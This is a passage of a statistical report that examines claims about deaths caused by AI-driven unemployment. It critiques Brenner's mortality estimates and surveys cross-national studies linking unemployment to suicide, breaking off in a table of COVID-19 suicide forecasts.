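# Unemployment, suicide and the mortality cost of job loss from AI

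## What it means to price job loss in deaths

Economists and sociologists have argued since at least the 1920s about whether scarce work, or the loss of a job, shortens lives. Unemployed people die at higher rates than people with jobs, and a larger share of them die by suicide. But in much of the rich world in the later twentieth century, the death rate of the whole population tended to fall when unemployment rose. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence are now interested in the question too. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, a figure for deaths per lost job would let them state the damage in lives and compare it with other dangers.

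In August 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and effort, made that comparison in full. The contributor put the chance that advanced AI brings sustained unemployment of 20% or more within twenty years at 30% to 50%, and assumed that each added percentage point of US unemployment causes 37,000 to 48,000 American deaths a year. The contributor estimated that unemployment above 20% for more than a year would cause over a million deaths a year, and that unemployment above 30% worldwide for several years could cause 100 million. The contributor concluded that economic disruption deserves as much attention as AI catastrophe, since a 50% chance of 50 million deaths and a 0.5% chance of 5 billion both come to 25 million expected deaths.

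That comparison depends entirely on the number of deaths assumed per percentage point of unemployment. Even if that number is right, a 16-point rise, from 4% to 20%, would cause 590,000 to 770,000 deaths a year. To reach the million, the contributor must also assume that the harm compounds as unemployment continues.

### Brenner's estimate

The figure goes back to the American sociologist Harvey Brenner, who testified to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress in 1979 that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment raised total American mortality by about 2%.

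Brenner worked with national time series, meaning one number a year for the whole United States for each of unemployment, income and deaths, over some four decades from the 1930s. He then fitted a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

D(t) = a + b0·U(t) + b1·U(t−1) + … + b5·U(t−5) + controls + error

Here D(t) is the death rate in year t, U(t) is the unemployment rate in that year, and U(t−1) and the terms after it are unemployment rates in earlier years. Economists call these earlier values lags. The equation includes them because high unemployment in 1958 might still cause deaths in 1960. The sum of the b's is the total effect of a one-point rise in unemployment on the death rate.

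That sum is the number of extra deaths per year once a rise in unemployment has lasted as long as the lags reach back. It is also the total number of extra deaths, spread over several years, from a rise that lasts one year and then ends. People who quote the sum tend to overlook this. Anyone who takes it as the number of deaths in each of the several years after a brief rise counts the same deaths repeatedly. The forum contributor comes close to doing this, with at least 40,000 extra deaths "annually over the following 2 to 5 years".

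In a 1976 report for the same committee, Brenner put the toll of a one-point rise sustained over six years at about 36,900 deaths, including 20,240 from cardiovascular disease, 920 suicides, 648 homicides and 495 from cirrhosis of the liver. More than thirty years later, an article on the American news site Common Dreams (2009) gave his estimate as 47,000 deaths for each point, or for each 1.5 million people out of work, including 26,000 from heart attacks, about 1,200 suicides, 831 murders and 635 deaths related to alcohol. Each of the later figures is about 1.3 times its 1976 counterpart, so they look like the old estimate scaled up for a bigger country. Scaling would make Brenner's results look steady over the decades whether or not they had held up, so their steadiness does not support the forum contributor's view that they had.

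Suicide accounts for under 3% of the deaths in both versions of Brenner's estimate, and heart disease for more than half.

### Why economists came to distrust it

*On estimating the social costs of national economic policy* (Cohen and Felson, 1979) critically examined Brenner's study in the year of his testimony, and econometricians then spent several years scrutinizing and rerunning his regressions. *Time series analysis of the relationship between unemployment and mortality* (Wagstaff, 1985) surveyed that work and concluded that Brenner's analyses gave no convincing evidence that unemployment causes premature deaths.

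The most serious problem is shared trends. Any two things that drift over the same decades will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Gerdtham and Ruhm (2002), in *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times*, point out that much of the movement in Brenner's unemployment series came from the long fall in joblessness after the Great Depression. Over the same years Americans ate better and gained access to antibiotics, and their health improved. A regression that omits nutrition and antibiotics attributes their benefits to falling unemployment, which makes unemployment look deadlier than it is.

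The choice of lags is another problem. An analyst who can link a jump in deaths to unemployment in the same year, two years earlier or five years earlier will usually find a version that fits, and forty or so yearly observations are too few to show whether the fit is due to chance. Gerdtham and Ruhm note that critics have long questioned how Brenner chose the length of his lags, the pattern he assumed their coefficients would follow, his choice of control variables and the plausibility of his results.

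A single country's history also provides no comparison group. War, rationing, new drugs and full employment all came to the United States in the 1940s, and no statistical technique can separate their effects using national totals alone. Later economists, especially Christopher Ruhm, used data on many places over the same years, which let them remove the effects of anything that hit every place at once. Gerdtham and Ruhm did this for 23 rich countries between 1960 and 1997. They found that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.4% fewer total deaths, though they also found some evidence of more suicides.

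Researchers who kept Brenner's general approach and corrected its faults found no consistent relationship. Their results changed with the country, period and cause of death they picked. These findings remove the support for the estimate of 37,000 to 48,000 deaths per percentage-point rise in unemployment, but they don't prove that losing a job is harmless. Gerdtham and Ruhm note that deaths among the jobless could rise while total mortality falls. The forum contributor, writing decades after these critiques, mentioned none of them and called the evidence "highly conclusive".

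### The calculation as a chain

Better numbers could go into the same calculation, so it is worth writing out:

cost = (jobs lost to AI) × (added risk of death per job lost) × (money value per death)

*Jobs lost to AI* means jobs that would have existed without AI and do not exist with it, over a stated period. An analyst can count them gross, as every job that disappears, or net of the new jobs that AI creates, and the two counts may differ greatly. The forum contributor cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 40% of employment worldwide is "exposed" to AI. That figure covers jobs that AI could affect, many of which may change without disappearing, so it does not measure job loss.

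*Added risk of death per job lost* is the difference between a person's chance of dying with the loss and without it. Researchers mostly publish a relative risk instead, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, so that 1.5 means 50% higher. To get from one to the other:

added risk = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

The number of deaths a relative risk adds depends on the baseline death rate. Roughly 4 in every 1,000 working-age Americans die each year, and about 0.2 in 1,000 die by suicide. A relative risk of 1.5 therefore adds 2 deaths per 1,000 people a year if it applies to all causes, and 0.1 per 1,000 if it applies to suicide. The total also depends heavily on whether the higher risk lasts one year or twenty.

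*Money value per death* is the value of a statistical life, the amount governments assign to preventing one expected death. American agencies use somewhat more than $10 million, which is rounded to $10 million here. Someone who only wants to count lives, as the forum contributor did, leaves out this link.

Brenner's later figure looks odd when converted to deaths per unemployed person. It comes to 47,000 deaths for 1.5 million people out of work, or about 31 per 1,000. If all of those deaths were among the newly jobless, their yearly risk of death would rise from about 4 in 1,000 to about 35. A defender could fairly answer that some of the deaths are among spouses, pensioners and workers afraid for their own jobs, but then the figure no longer measures the risk to the person who lost the job.

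### Three exposures and two outcomes

Researchers have measured the middle link for three different exposures, and people who borrow the results often mix them up.

The *unemployment rate* is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. It describes a whole place, and a change in it affects everyone there, including people who keep their jobs but work fewer hours or drive less. American officials calculate it from a household survey that counts unemployed people whether or not they receive benefits, although the forum contributor wrote that it covers only those who do. People who give up looking for work are not counted, so the rate can understate a collapse in work. The contributor, the Common Dreams article and many other sources use "1%" to mean one percentage point. A rise from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%.

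*Being unemployed* describes a person's situation at a given moment. The unemployed include people whose factory closed, but also people who resigned, people who have just left school and people who lost their last job because of illness.

*Being displaced* is the event of losing a job because the employer closes, shrinks or no longer needs the work, not because of anything the worker did. This comes closest to what AI might do to someone. Many displaced workers find a new job within months and hardly show up in the unemployment rate.

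The forum contributor cites Brenner and a 2004 study led by Margaretha Voss to support the 2% figure. Voss's study compared Swedish twins who had experienced unemployment with twins who had not. Because it compared individuals, it cannot show how a one-point rise in the national unemployment rate affects national mortality.

*All-cause mortality* includes every death, and suicide is a small part of it. The two can move in opposite directions, as they may have done in the 23 countries Gerdtham and Ruhm studied.

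Suppose AI displaces 1.5 million American workers in a year. At the end of the year, 1 million have new jobs, 200,000 have stopped looking and 300,000 are still looking. The Common Dreams article counts 1.5 million people out of work as one point of unemployment, so on that scale the 300,000 still looking add 0.2 points to the unemployment rate. The relative risks in the last two rows are invented round numbers. The calculation uses a total of 3.1 million American deaths a year.

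| Exposure and source of the risk | Extra deaths, all causes | Extra suicides |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 million treated as unemployed, one point, Brenner's later figures | 47,000 | 1,200 |
| Unemployment rate up 0.2 points, Brenner's later figures | 9,400 | 240 |
| Unemployment rate up 0.2 points, Gerdtham and Ruhm | 2,500 fewer | no figure used |
| 1.5 million displaced people, relative risk 1.25 | 1,500 | 75 |
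| 300,000 people still unemployed, relative risk 2 | 1,200 | 60 |

The same layoffs cost $470 billion in the first row, which counts every death, and $600 million in the last row, which counts only suicides. In the third row they save $25 billion. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement between researchers, but much of it comes from the rows answering different questions, so pairing a number from one row with the caption from another can badly misstate the cost.

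### Moving together without one causing the other

Unemployed people die by suicide more often than people in work. Some of that gap may come from losing the job and the income, and some comes from risks that people already had. Depression, alcohol dependence or a long physical illness can make a person lose a job, and each also raises the risk of suicide. Economists call this selection, and a researcher who compares the two groups without knowing their earlier health will attribute to unemployment some deaths that illness caused.

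One way to look for selection is to compare periods of low and high unemployment. When jobs are plentiful, the few people who lose them are more likely to have been unwell beforehand. In a slump, whole workforces lose their jobs at once, including healthy people. Gerdtham and Ruhm cite a Finnish study in which Pekka Martikainen and Tapani Valkonen followed people who lost jobs in both kinds of period. The link between unemployment and later death weakened as unemployment rose, as expected if selection explains part of it. But selection need not explain all of it. Gerdtham and Ruhm also cite Canadian work by Vivian Hamilton and colleagues, who allowed for unemployment and mental health to affect each other and still found that unemployment harmed mental health.

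Unemployment and suicide can also rise together across a whole country because they share a cause. A financial crisis pushes up unemployment, but it may also leave families in debt, cause people to lose their homes and lead governments to cut health services. These harms also reach people who still have jobs. An aggregate study, which relates rates for whole countries or regions, cannot show whether the people who died had lost work. If suicides and unemployment both rise in a crisis year, job loss may have caused the extra deaths, or the crisis may have caused them in other ways. Suicide almost never has a single cause, so even a sound estimate of the effect of unemployment describes a change in risk across a population and does not explain a particular death.

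Estimates can also be off by chance, so researchers report each one with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. They call the result non-significant when that range includes no effect. Suppose a study finds that one more point of unemployment goes with a relative risk of suicide of 1.01, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.03. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so the best estimate is 490 more deaths, but the data are compatible with anything from 490 fewer to about 1,500 more. That result does not show that unemployment has no effect on suicide, and it does not rule out Brenner's estimate of 1,200. An interval from 0.999 to 1.001 would also be non-significant, but it would rule out any effect larger than about 50 deaths a year in either direction.

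A statistically significant estimate of deaths from job loss can still be wrong, because its confidence interval accounts only for chance. The interval does not account for shared trends, illness that came before the job loss, or a common cause of job loss and death. An estimate from forty years of American data can have a narrow interval and still mostly reflect the arrival of antibiotics.

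## Comparisons between countries

Researchers who pool data from many countries have the comparison group that Brenner lacked. If a recession raises unemployment in Spain but not in Norway, and both countries get the same new drugs, a difference in how their suicide rates change is at least some evidence of the recession's effect.

Suicide rates differ between countries for many reasons that have little to do with jobs, including religion, drinking and the way officials classify deaths, so comparing countries with high and low unemployment is not enough to show how unemployment affects suicide. *Do Labor Market Institutions Influence Suicide Mortality?* (Breuer and Rottmann, 2014) uses suicide rates from 25 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for 1970 to 2011. The average rate for men ran from 5.5 per 100,000 in Greece to 43.5 in Hungary. Greece usually had higher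 unemployment than Hungary, so a comparison of only those two countries would suggest that unemployment protects people from suicide.

The usual remedy is a fixed-effects panel, a regression on many places over many years that compares each place with itself. Breuer and Rottmann's version looks like this:

100 × ln s(i,t) = a(i) + b·U(i,t) + controls + error

Here s(i,t) is the suicide rate in country i in year t, and U(i,t) is the unemployment rate. The constant a(i) for each country accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Greece and Hungary, so b is estimated from changes within each country over time. Because the equation uses 100 times the logarithm of the suicide rate, b is roughly the percentage change in that rate when unemployment rises by one percentage point. Many researchers also add a constant for each year to remove shocks common to all countries, and some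 add a straight-line trend for each country.

### Extra suicides per point of unemployment

The best-known European estimate comes from Stuckler, Basu and colleagues (2009), who studied 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. According to a later review, *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*, they found that each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 0.79% rise in suicides among people under 65 (confidence interval 0.16% to 1.42%). That is about 310 additional deaths a year across the EU (range 60 to 550). Rises in unemployment of more than three percentage points were associated with a 4.45% rise in suicides (0.65% to 8.24%).

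The same review lists a study of 23 EU countries for 2000 to 2010 in which suicide rises 34.1% for each percentage point of unemployment, which cannot be right. Spanish unemployment rose by about 12 points between 2007 and 2010. At 34.1% a point, Spain's suicide rate would have grown fivefold even without compounding, but in Breuer and Rottmann's data the rate for Spanish men stayed between 8.7 and 13.9 per 100,000.

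Breuer and Rottmann's own estimates are larger than Stuckler's. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 1.28% more suicides among men and 2.25% more among women. Neighbouring countries share recessions and each year resembles the last, so their 731 country-years contain less information than 731 independent observations would. Allowing for this raised the standard error for men from 0.24 to 0.41. The resulting 95% interval is 0.5% to 2.1% for men and 1.2% to 3.3% for women.

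The period studied matters even more. The figure for men was 2.12% in a check that used data up to 2005, but 0.48%, with an interval that reaches down to zero, in another that also dropped the years before 1985. Women's figures fell from 2.95% to 1.11%. The sign of the effect holds, but its size for men changes by a factor of four, although Breuer and Rottmann call their results robust. Much of the effect seems to come from the 1970s and early 1980s, when European unemployment climbed from its post-war lows and many other things also changed.

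*The impact of macroeconomic factors on suicide in 175 countries* (Meda, Slongo and colleagues, 2021) covered a much larger population, with about 21 million suicides between 1991 and 2017. Meda and colleagues reported a relative risk of 1.01 for men for each 1% increase in unemployment, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.01, which they equated to 5,000 more male deaths a year worldwide. At ages 30 to 59 the increase was 2% to 3%. Because the estimate of 1.01 is given to only two decimals, it could stand for an increase of anywhere from 0.5% to nearly 1.5%. They also give the figure for men "with respect to females", which suggests that it measures how much more men's risk rises than women's, and so may not be the whole effect on men. They conclude that men who have lost their jobs are at higher risk, which may well be true but cannot be established from national rates.

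*Unemployment, global economic crises and suicides* (Huikari and Korhonen, 2020) covered 21 OECD countries from 1960 to 2011 and found that higher unemployment was associated with more suicides in almost every age group. Among men under 45 it found a threshold, with suicides responding to marked rises in unemployment during global crises. Economic crises had no effect on suicides among people aged 45 to 64, which is odd if the mechanism is job loss, since older workers often struggle most to find new work.

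### Nordt's 45,000

The cross-national estimate people usually quote comes from *Modelling suicide and unemployment* (Nordt, Warnke and colleagues, 2015), which found that about 45,000 of 233,000 suicides a year were associated with unemployment. The study used deaths reported to the World Health Organization and economic data from the International Monetary Fund for 63 countries from 2000 to 2011. It split each country by sex and four age groups, giving 504 groups, and fitted a random coefficient model, which gives each group its own starting level and trend and treats these as draws from a common distribution.

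The 63 countries did not include China or India (World Economic Forum, *The link between unemployment and suicide*, 2015), so the number is not a worldwide total, although it is often described as one. The 233,000 suicides are less than a third of the roughly 800,000 in the world each year.

The 45,000 comes from a relative risk. Nordt and colleagues found that unemployment raised the risk of suicide by about 20% to 30% in all four of their world regions. If a risk factor multiplies the death rate by RR, then the share of all deaths that go with it is:

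share = (RR − 1) / RR

For a relative risk of 1.24, the share of suicides related to unemployment is 0.24/1.24, or 19%, and 19% of 233,000 is about 45,000. A 2022 review, *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors*, omitted this division and reported that 20% to 30% of suicides were related to unemployment. The correct range is 17% to 23%.

What is the 24% higher than? It has to be higher than the rate in some imagined situation, and the published figures make it possible to work out which one. Claire Niedzwiedz, who summarised the study for the National Elf Service, a British site that explains health research to clinicians, gives two of the model's predictions. A rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% goes with 6.1% more suicides, and a rise from 12% to 15% with only 2.2% more. A simple curve reproduces both:

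suicide rate ∝ (1 + U)^0.105

This curve is reconstructed from the published numbers and may differ in detail from the formula that Nordt and colleagues fitted. With unemployment at 7%, it gives a relative risk of 1.24 compared with zero unemployment, and so about 45,700 deaths, close to the published total of 45,000. The published total is therefore the difference between the actual number of deaths and the number expected if nobody had been unemployed.

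No policy could reduce unemployment to zero, and no recession starts from there, because some people are always between jobs. On the reconstructed curve, about 14,000 of the 45,000 deaths come from the step between 0% and 1% unemployment. Few countries are ever in that range, so nearly a third of the total depends on the shape of the curve where there is hardly any data.

One more point of unemployment adds far fewer deaths than the average per point. Dividing 45,000 deaths by 7 points gives an average of 6,400, but on the curve a rise from 7% to 8% increases suicides by 1.2%, or 2,900 deaths. A rise from 3% to 4% increases them by 2.4%, and one from 20% to 21% by 0.5%. The error from using the average is larger for a very large shock. For a rise from 7% to 23%, scaling the 45,000 in proportion would give 103,000 extra suicides a year in the 63 countries, while the curve gives about 28,500.

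Other studies suggest that sudden large rises in unemployment do more harm per point than small ones. Stuckler found a larger effect for rises above three points, and Huikari and Korhonen found a threshold for young men. These findings and the flattening curve can both hold, because the curve concerns how high unemployment already is and these findings concern how fast it rises. No panel has enough cases of unemployment jumping from 4% to 20% to show what would happen if AI caused such a jump.

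Nordt and colleagues also compared years, and estimated that suicides associated with unemployment rose from 41,148 in 2007 to 46,131 in 2009, an increase of 4,983. The World Economic Forum described the first figure as "identified cases of suicide", but both figures are model estimates. The 12% rise it reports is only in suicides associated with unemployment, and the increase is about 2% of all 233,000 suicides. Nordt and colleagues point out that the yearly total of unemployment-related suicides is nine times the increase during the crisis, and reasonably conclude that prevention should not wait for a recession. For estimating the effect of a new shock, however, the increase is the relevant figure.

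The published intervals are narrow, at about 4% either side, but they leave out the uncertainty from choosing the model. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the researchers tried four economic indicators, linear and non-linear forms, and several time lags, and kept the version that fit best. The intervals are calculated as if that version were the only one considered. Nordt's model later became the basis for forecasts of suicides during the COVID-19 pandemic, and those forecasts were then tested against actual events.

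### Suicides that came before the unemployment

In the best-fitting version of the model, suicides rose about six months before unemployment did. If people died because they had lost their jobs, the deaths should have come after the job losses.

Nordt's own explanation, reported in Healio's *Unemployment linked to roughly 45,000 suicides per year* (2015), is that job losses may not all have an equal impact and that an unexpected rise in unemployment may cause more insecurity where being out of work is uncommon. Workers usually have some warning of job losses, because orders fall, managers announce a restructuring, and colleagues on temporary contracts leave first. The University of Zurich, where Nordt worked, added that suicides also rose among people over 65, most of whom had no job to lose. It took this as a sign that unemployment also harms people around the unemployed.

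The same facts are also consistent with a common cause of unemployment and suicide. Unemployment tends to lag behind the rest of the economy because firms cut spending and hours before they cut staff. A credit crunch can leave households unable to pay their debts months before layoffs appear in the statistics. Niedzwiedz lists financial strain, relationship breakdown and austerity measures among the factors that may raise suicide risk in a recession, and she warns that the study cannot show that unemployment causes suicide. The researchers also had no data on mental illness.

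Another possible explanation is smoothing. Both data sources are yearly, so a six-month shift can only come from blending the unemployment rates of neighbouring years, and the blend may fit better only because it is smoother.

Whichever explanation is right, this study's risk estimate fits poorly with the calculation this report is testing. Multiplying it by a number of laid-off workers would attribute to those workers some deaths that happened before the layoffs and others among pensioners. The estimate is better read as the effect of a worsening labour market on a whole population.

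### Studies that found little or nothing

*Income inequality, unemployment, and suicide* (Andres, 2005) covers 15 European countries from 1970 to 1998. After allowing for a separate linear trend in each country, it found that suicide rates were "not sensitive" to unemployment, although they still responded to economic growth, fertility and alcohol consumption. *The Socioeconomic Determinants of Suicide in OECD Countries* (Kaya Ay, 2025) used a fixed-effects panel of 30 countries from 2007 to 2020 and also found no significant relationship between unemployment and suicide, though unemployment benefits seemed to protect people.

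Neither finding comes with a confidence interval, but we can guess how wide one would be. Breuer and Rottmann got their standard error of 0.41 from 731 country-years, while Andres had at most 435 and Kaya Ay at most 420. If their data were equally noisy, their standard errors would be a little over 0.5, and an estimate of zero would have an interval from about −1% to +1%. Stuckler's 0.79% is well within that interval. Breuer and Rottmann's 1.28% for men is just outside it, but would be inside if either null study's estimate were slightly above zero. These null results are therefore weak evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one.

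Kim and Cho (2017), in *Does Unstable Employment Have an Association with Suicide Rates among the Young?*, studied only people aged 25 to 34, in 20 OECD countries from 1994 to 2010. Unemployment was not significantly associated with suicide rates for either sex, and its coefficient differed in sign between groups. They suspect the unemployment rate is a poor measure for this age group because it leaves out students, people who look after a home and people who have given up looking for work, and many young adults are in one of these groups. A country could lose many jobs for young adults with little change in its unemployment rate.

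Neumayer's panel of up to 68 countries for 1980 to 1999 is often listed among null results, including by Kim and Cho. But Neumayer (2003), in *Are socioeconomic factors valid determinants of suicide?*, concluded that economic and social factors do affect suicide rates, in line with theory, and that the fixed-effects results did not differ systematically from simpler ones. Both descriptions can be accurate if unemployment was one of the few factors that did not matter, but Neumayer cannot be cited as a sceptic about the economy in general. In the same year, Neumayer (2003), in *Socioeconomic factors and suicide rates at large-unit aggregate levels*, replied to two researchers who had found hardly any economic or social effects on suicide across American states, and showed that their result did not carry over to countries.

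The only null result with a usable interval comes from *Suicide and economic uncertainty* (Er, Demir and Sari, 2023), which covers 141 countries from 2000 to 2019. It estimates a −0.1% change in suicide per point of unemployment, with an interval from about −2.2% to +2.1%. That interval is compatible with nearly every positive estimate above, and also with a protective effect of the same size. When Er and colleagues excluded 16 countries with exceptionally high or low suicide rates, including Russia, South Korea, Lesotho, Turkey and Jamaica, the estimate became +1.0%, with an interval from 0.4% to 1.6%. The study therefore found an effect of unemployment only after excluding about a ninth of the countries.

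The table applies each estimate to the roughly 49,000 Americans who die by suicide each year, about 39,000 of them men, so that the estimates can be compared. Nordt's figure is for a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5%, on the reconstructed curve. Stuckler's estimate was for people under 65, but the table applies it to all ages.

| Source | Change in suicides per point | 95% interval | Extra American suicides a year |
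|---|---|---|---|
| Stuckler and colleagues, 26 countries | +0.79% | 0.16% to 1.42% | 390 |
| Breuer and Rottmann, 1970–2011 | men +1.28%, women +2.25% | 0.5% to 2.1%, 1.2% to 3.3% | 720 |
| Breuer and Rottmann, 1985–2005 | men +0.48%, women +1.11% | 0.0% to 1.0%, 0.2% to 2.0% | 300 |
| Nordt and colleagues, 63 countries | +1.9% | none for a single point | 950 |
| Meda and colleagues, 175 countries | men +1% | 0% to 1%, rounded | 390 men |
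| Er and colleagues, all countries | −0.1% | −2.2% to +2.1% | 50 fewer |
| Er and colleagues, without 16 countries | +1.0% | 0.4% to 1.6% | 490 |

Brenner's later figure was 1,200 suicides per percentage point of unemployment, which is higher than every central estimate here, but not far higher. Studies of suicide are not evidence about deaths from heart disease and other illnesses, however, and these make up nearly all the deaths in the forum contributor's estimate.

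### Why the regressions disagree

Garvey and Kennelly reviewed this literature in *The Socioeconomic Determinants of Suicide in the OECD* and then built models for 13 countries. They found that results varied widely between studies. A good part of this variation can be traced to its sources.

Some studies compare countries with each other, and others compare a country with its own past. *On determinants of national suicide rates* (Dmitriev, 2023) compares 173 countries in 2016. It averages over the roughly 134 million regressions that can be built from 27 candidate explanations, giving more weight to those that fit better. Unemployment was a strong predictor, but the direction of the association depended on the type of suicide rate. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.16 fewer suicides per 100,000 people in crude rates, which are deaths divided by population,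 and with 0.25 more in age-standardised rates, which adjust every country to the same age profile. The average rate was about 9 per 100,000, so these estimates correspond to roughly −2% and +3%.

Dmitriev's second paper, *Have socioeconomic determinants of national suicide rates changed over 20 years?* (2024), repeats the exercise for 172 countries in each year from 2000 to 2019, with 25 candidate explanations. Unemployment failed his robustness test until about 2005 but passed it in later years, and its estimated effect has grown since 2013. It ranked fifteenth among the candidates in 2000 and fourth in 2019. The test is lenient, requiring a ratio of estimate to standard error above 1, where the usual standard is about 2. These are still comparisons between countries, so they don't show that suicides rise when a country's unemployment does.

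Panel studies avoid that trap, but researchers have to decide how much of each country's history to remove. Unemployment in much of western Europe drifted upwards from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. A model without country trends counts that drift as evidence, and so attributes to unemployment the effects of anything else that drifted at the same time, which was Brenner's problem. A model with country trends, like the one Andres used, keeps only the deviations from the drift. If people are harmed by long, slow rises in unemployment, his model removed the effect he was looking for. The choice of whether to include country trends is probably the main reason his results differ from Breuer and Rottmann's. Even without these trends, little variation is left to analyse, since Breuer and Rottmann found that constants for each country and each year already account for 88% of the variation in suicide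 rates.

The meaning of an unemployment estimate depends on which other variables the study controls for. Breuer and Rottmann hold economic growth constant, and find that each point of growth is associated with about 0.45% fewer suicides among men. For a recession that lowers growth by five points and raises unemployment by three, their model predicts about 6% more suicides among men, with a little under 4% attributed to unemployment and the rest to growth. A study that did not control for growth would attribute most of the growth share to unemployment, and so report a larger unemployment effect from the same data.

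Controls can also remove part of the effect being measured. Er and colleagues control for the prevalence of depression in each country. If job loss causes depression, and depression raises the risk of suicide, their estimate of unemployment's effect excludes the harm done through depression. Kim and Cho left mental health out of their model for this reason. Breuer and Rottmann's controls for the divorce rate and life expectancy raise a similar problem, since unemployment may affect both.

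The link between unemployment and suicide also varies with a country's income. In *Does unemployment increase suicide rates?*, Noh (2009) let the effect vary with income per person in a panel of OECD countries and found that higher unemployment was associated with more suicides in the richer countries and fewer in the poorer ones. Er and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split their sample. Each percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 0.8% more suicides in high-income countries, while the estimates for middle-income and low-income countries were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. One reason may be that the unemployment rate is less informative in poor countries, where people without savings or benefits cannot afford to be out of work and take whatever informal job they can find. Pooled estimates therefore depend on which countries a study includes,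 and the high-income estimates are the ones to use for job loss from AI in rich countries. Nordt and colleagues did find similar effects in all four of their regions, but they chose their 63 countries partly for the completeness of their data, which favours countries with well-run statistical offices.

Officials miss or misclassify suicides more often than most other causes of death, and more often in poorer countries. If a country always records half of its suicides, a fixed-effects model in logarithms is unaffected, because the percentage changes are the same. But if recording improves from 50% to 60%, recorded suicides rise by 20% although nobody's risk has changed. By the central estimates in the table, unemployment would have to shift by at least eight points to produce a rise that large. Where death registration is incomplete, the World Health Organization fills the gaps with model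 estimates. The unemployment series that Er and colleagues used is also modelled, by the International Labour Organization. Going from 25 countries to 175 adds observations, but many of the new ones rely partly on model estimates.

The effect is also hard to detect because it is small. In most years unemployment in a rich country changes by less than a percentage point. A country of five million people with 10 suicides per 100,000 has about 500 a year, and chance alone typically shifts that number by about 22, or 4.5%, which would hide an effect of 1%. Only the few large recessions provide much information, and each usually affects several countries at once, so a panel of 700 country-years may contain only a handful of separate events.

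Studies of employment protection, meaning laws that make it harder to dismiss workers, show how fragile these comparisons are. Breuer and Rottmann found that stricter protection was associated with more suicides, about 13% more among men for each step on a scale that ranged from 0 to 5 in their data, whereas Kim and Cho found more suicides with weaker protection. Both teams used OECD indicators and overlapping sets of countries. They studied different periods and age groups, and each offers a plausible explanation, but their findings have opposite implications for policy.

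### Economic uncertainty as a rival predictor

If suicides rise before unemployment does, the unemployment rate may be a proxy for something that changes earlier. Several researchers have proposed that this is economic uncertainty. Er and colleagues measured uncertainty with the World Uncertainty Index, which counts how often the word "uncertainty" and its variants appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's quarterly country reports, relative to each report's length. Because one publisher writes all the reports in a common format, the index is easier to compare between countries than earlier indexes that counted words in national newspapers.

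Er and colleagues' regression included constants for each country and year, and controlled for income, population, depression, anxiety and unemployment. A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty was associated with about 1.4% more suicides, with a wide interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. The paper reports 0.14%, apparently by mistake. Er and colleagues divided the coefficient by the average suicide rate, but in this kind of regression it is already a proportional change. Without the 16 extreme countries, the estimate is 1.2%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.1%. The previous year's uncertainty predicted suicides about as well as the same year's.

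In the smaller set of countries, uncertainty and unemployment both had significant effects when included together, so they seem to provide partly separate information. The uncertainty index also responds to much more than the economy. It has peaked around terrorist attacks, the SARS outbreak, wars and the Brexit vote, any of which could affect people's state of mind without affecting their jobs.

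Er and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that uncertainty raises suicide only in high-income countries, which they attribute to people there having more to lose. The coefficient is 0.22 in high-income countries and 0.26 in middle-income ones. The first is significant at the 10% level, a loose test, and the second is not, but only because the middle-income data are noisier. There is no good evidence that the two groups differ. Low-income countries have a negative coefficient, but its confidence interval includes zero.

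Claveria matched suicide rates in 183 countries between 2000 and 2019 to a single global index of uncertainty about economic policy, with controls for unemployment and growth, and Er and colleagues report that higher uncertainty in one year went with more suicides in the next. A global index has the same value for every country in a given year, so the panel contains only twenty values of uncertainty. The analysis also cannot include a constant for each year, because those constants would absorb the index. It therefore has the same weakness as Brenner's national time series, and its result is much less persuasive than one would expect from a panel of 183 countries.

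The idea that uncertainty itself contributes to deaths is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is rather thin. If it is right, deaths from an economic shock need not track the number of people who end up out of work. Widespread fear of job losses could do harm even if few jobs were lost, and a count of lost jobs would not include that harm.

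## The pandemic as a test of the forecasts

In the spring of 2020 governments shut large parts of their economies to slow COVID-19, and several researchers forecast how many more people would die by suicide because of the lost jobs. They combined a forecast of unemployment with a coefficient linking unemployment to suicide, estimated from earlier years. Anyone who estimates deaths from AI job loss has to do the same. Most of the death counts were available within two years, so these are among the few such forecasts that anyone can check.

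### Forecasts for the world, the United States and Canada

Kawohl and Nordt (2020), two of the researchers behind the estimate of 45,000 suicides associated with unemployment, made the worldwide forecast. They used job losses that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, had projected in March 2020: 5.3 million in a low scenario and 24.7 million in a high one. These losses would raise world unemployment from 4.94% to 5.09% or 5.64%. Kawohl and Nordt's 2015 model then gave 2,135 or 9,570 more suicides a year. The curve reconstructed from that model earlier in this report gives almost the same numbers when applied to the world's 800,000 yearly suicides, so the forecast applies the model to every country, though the model was fitted without China or India. Kawohl and Nordt meant the forecast as a warning to health services, and urged them to prepare at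 once because suicides had risen before unemployment did in 2008.

In *Preventing suicide in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McIntyre and Lee (2020) fitted a trend regression to American data for 1999 to 2018. The suicide rate grew by 1.85% a year, and each percentage point increase in unemployment was associated with 1.0% more suicides. They then projected suicides for 2020 and 2021 under three unemployment scenarios. With unemployment almost unchanged, they projected 51,657 suicides in 2020 and 53,480 in 2021. The moderate scenario gave 52,728 and 55,644, a total of 3,235 more over the two years. The extreme scenario, with unemployment near the level of the Great Depression, gave 8,164 more. In *Projected increases in suicide in Canada as a consequence of COVID-19*, McIntyre and Lee applied the same method to Canadian data and projected 418 to 2,114 additional suicides.

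| Forecast | Unemployment assumed | Added suicides | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, low | 5.09% | 2,135 a year | 6.5% in 2020 |
| World, high | 5.64% | 9,570 a year | 6.5% in 2020 |
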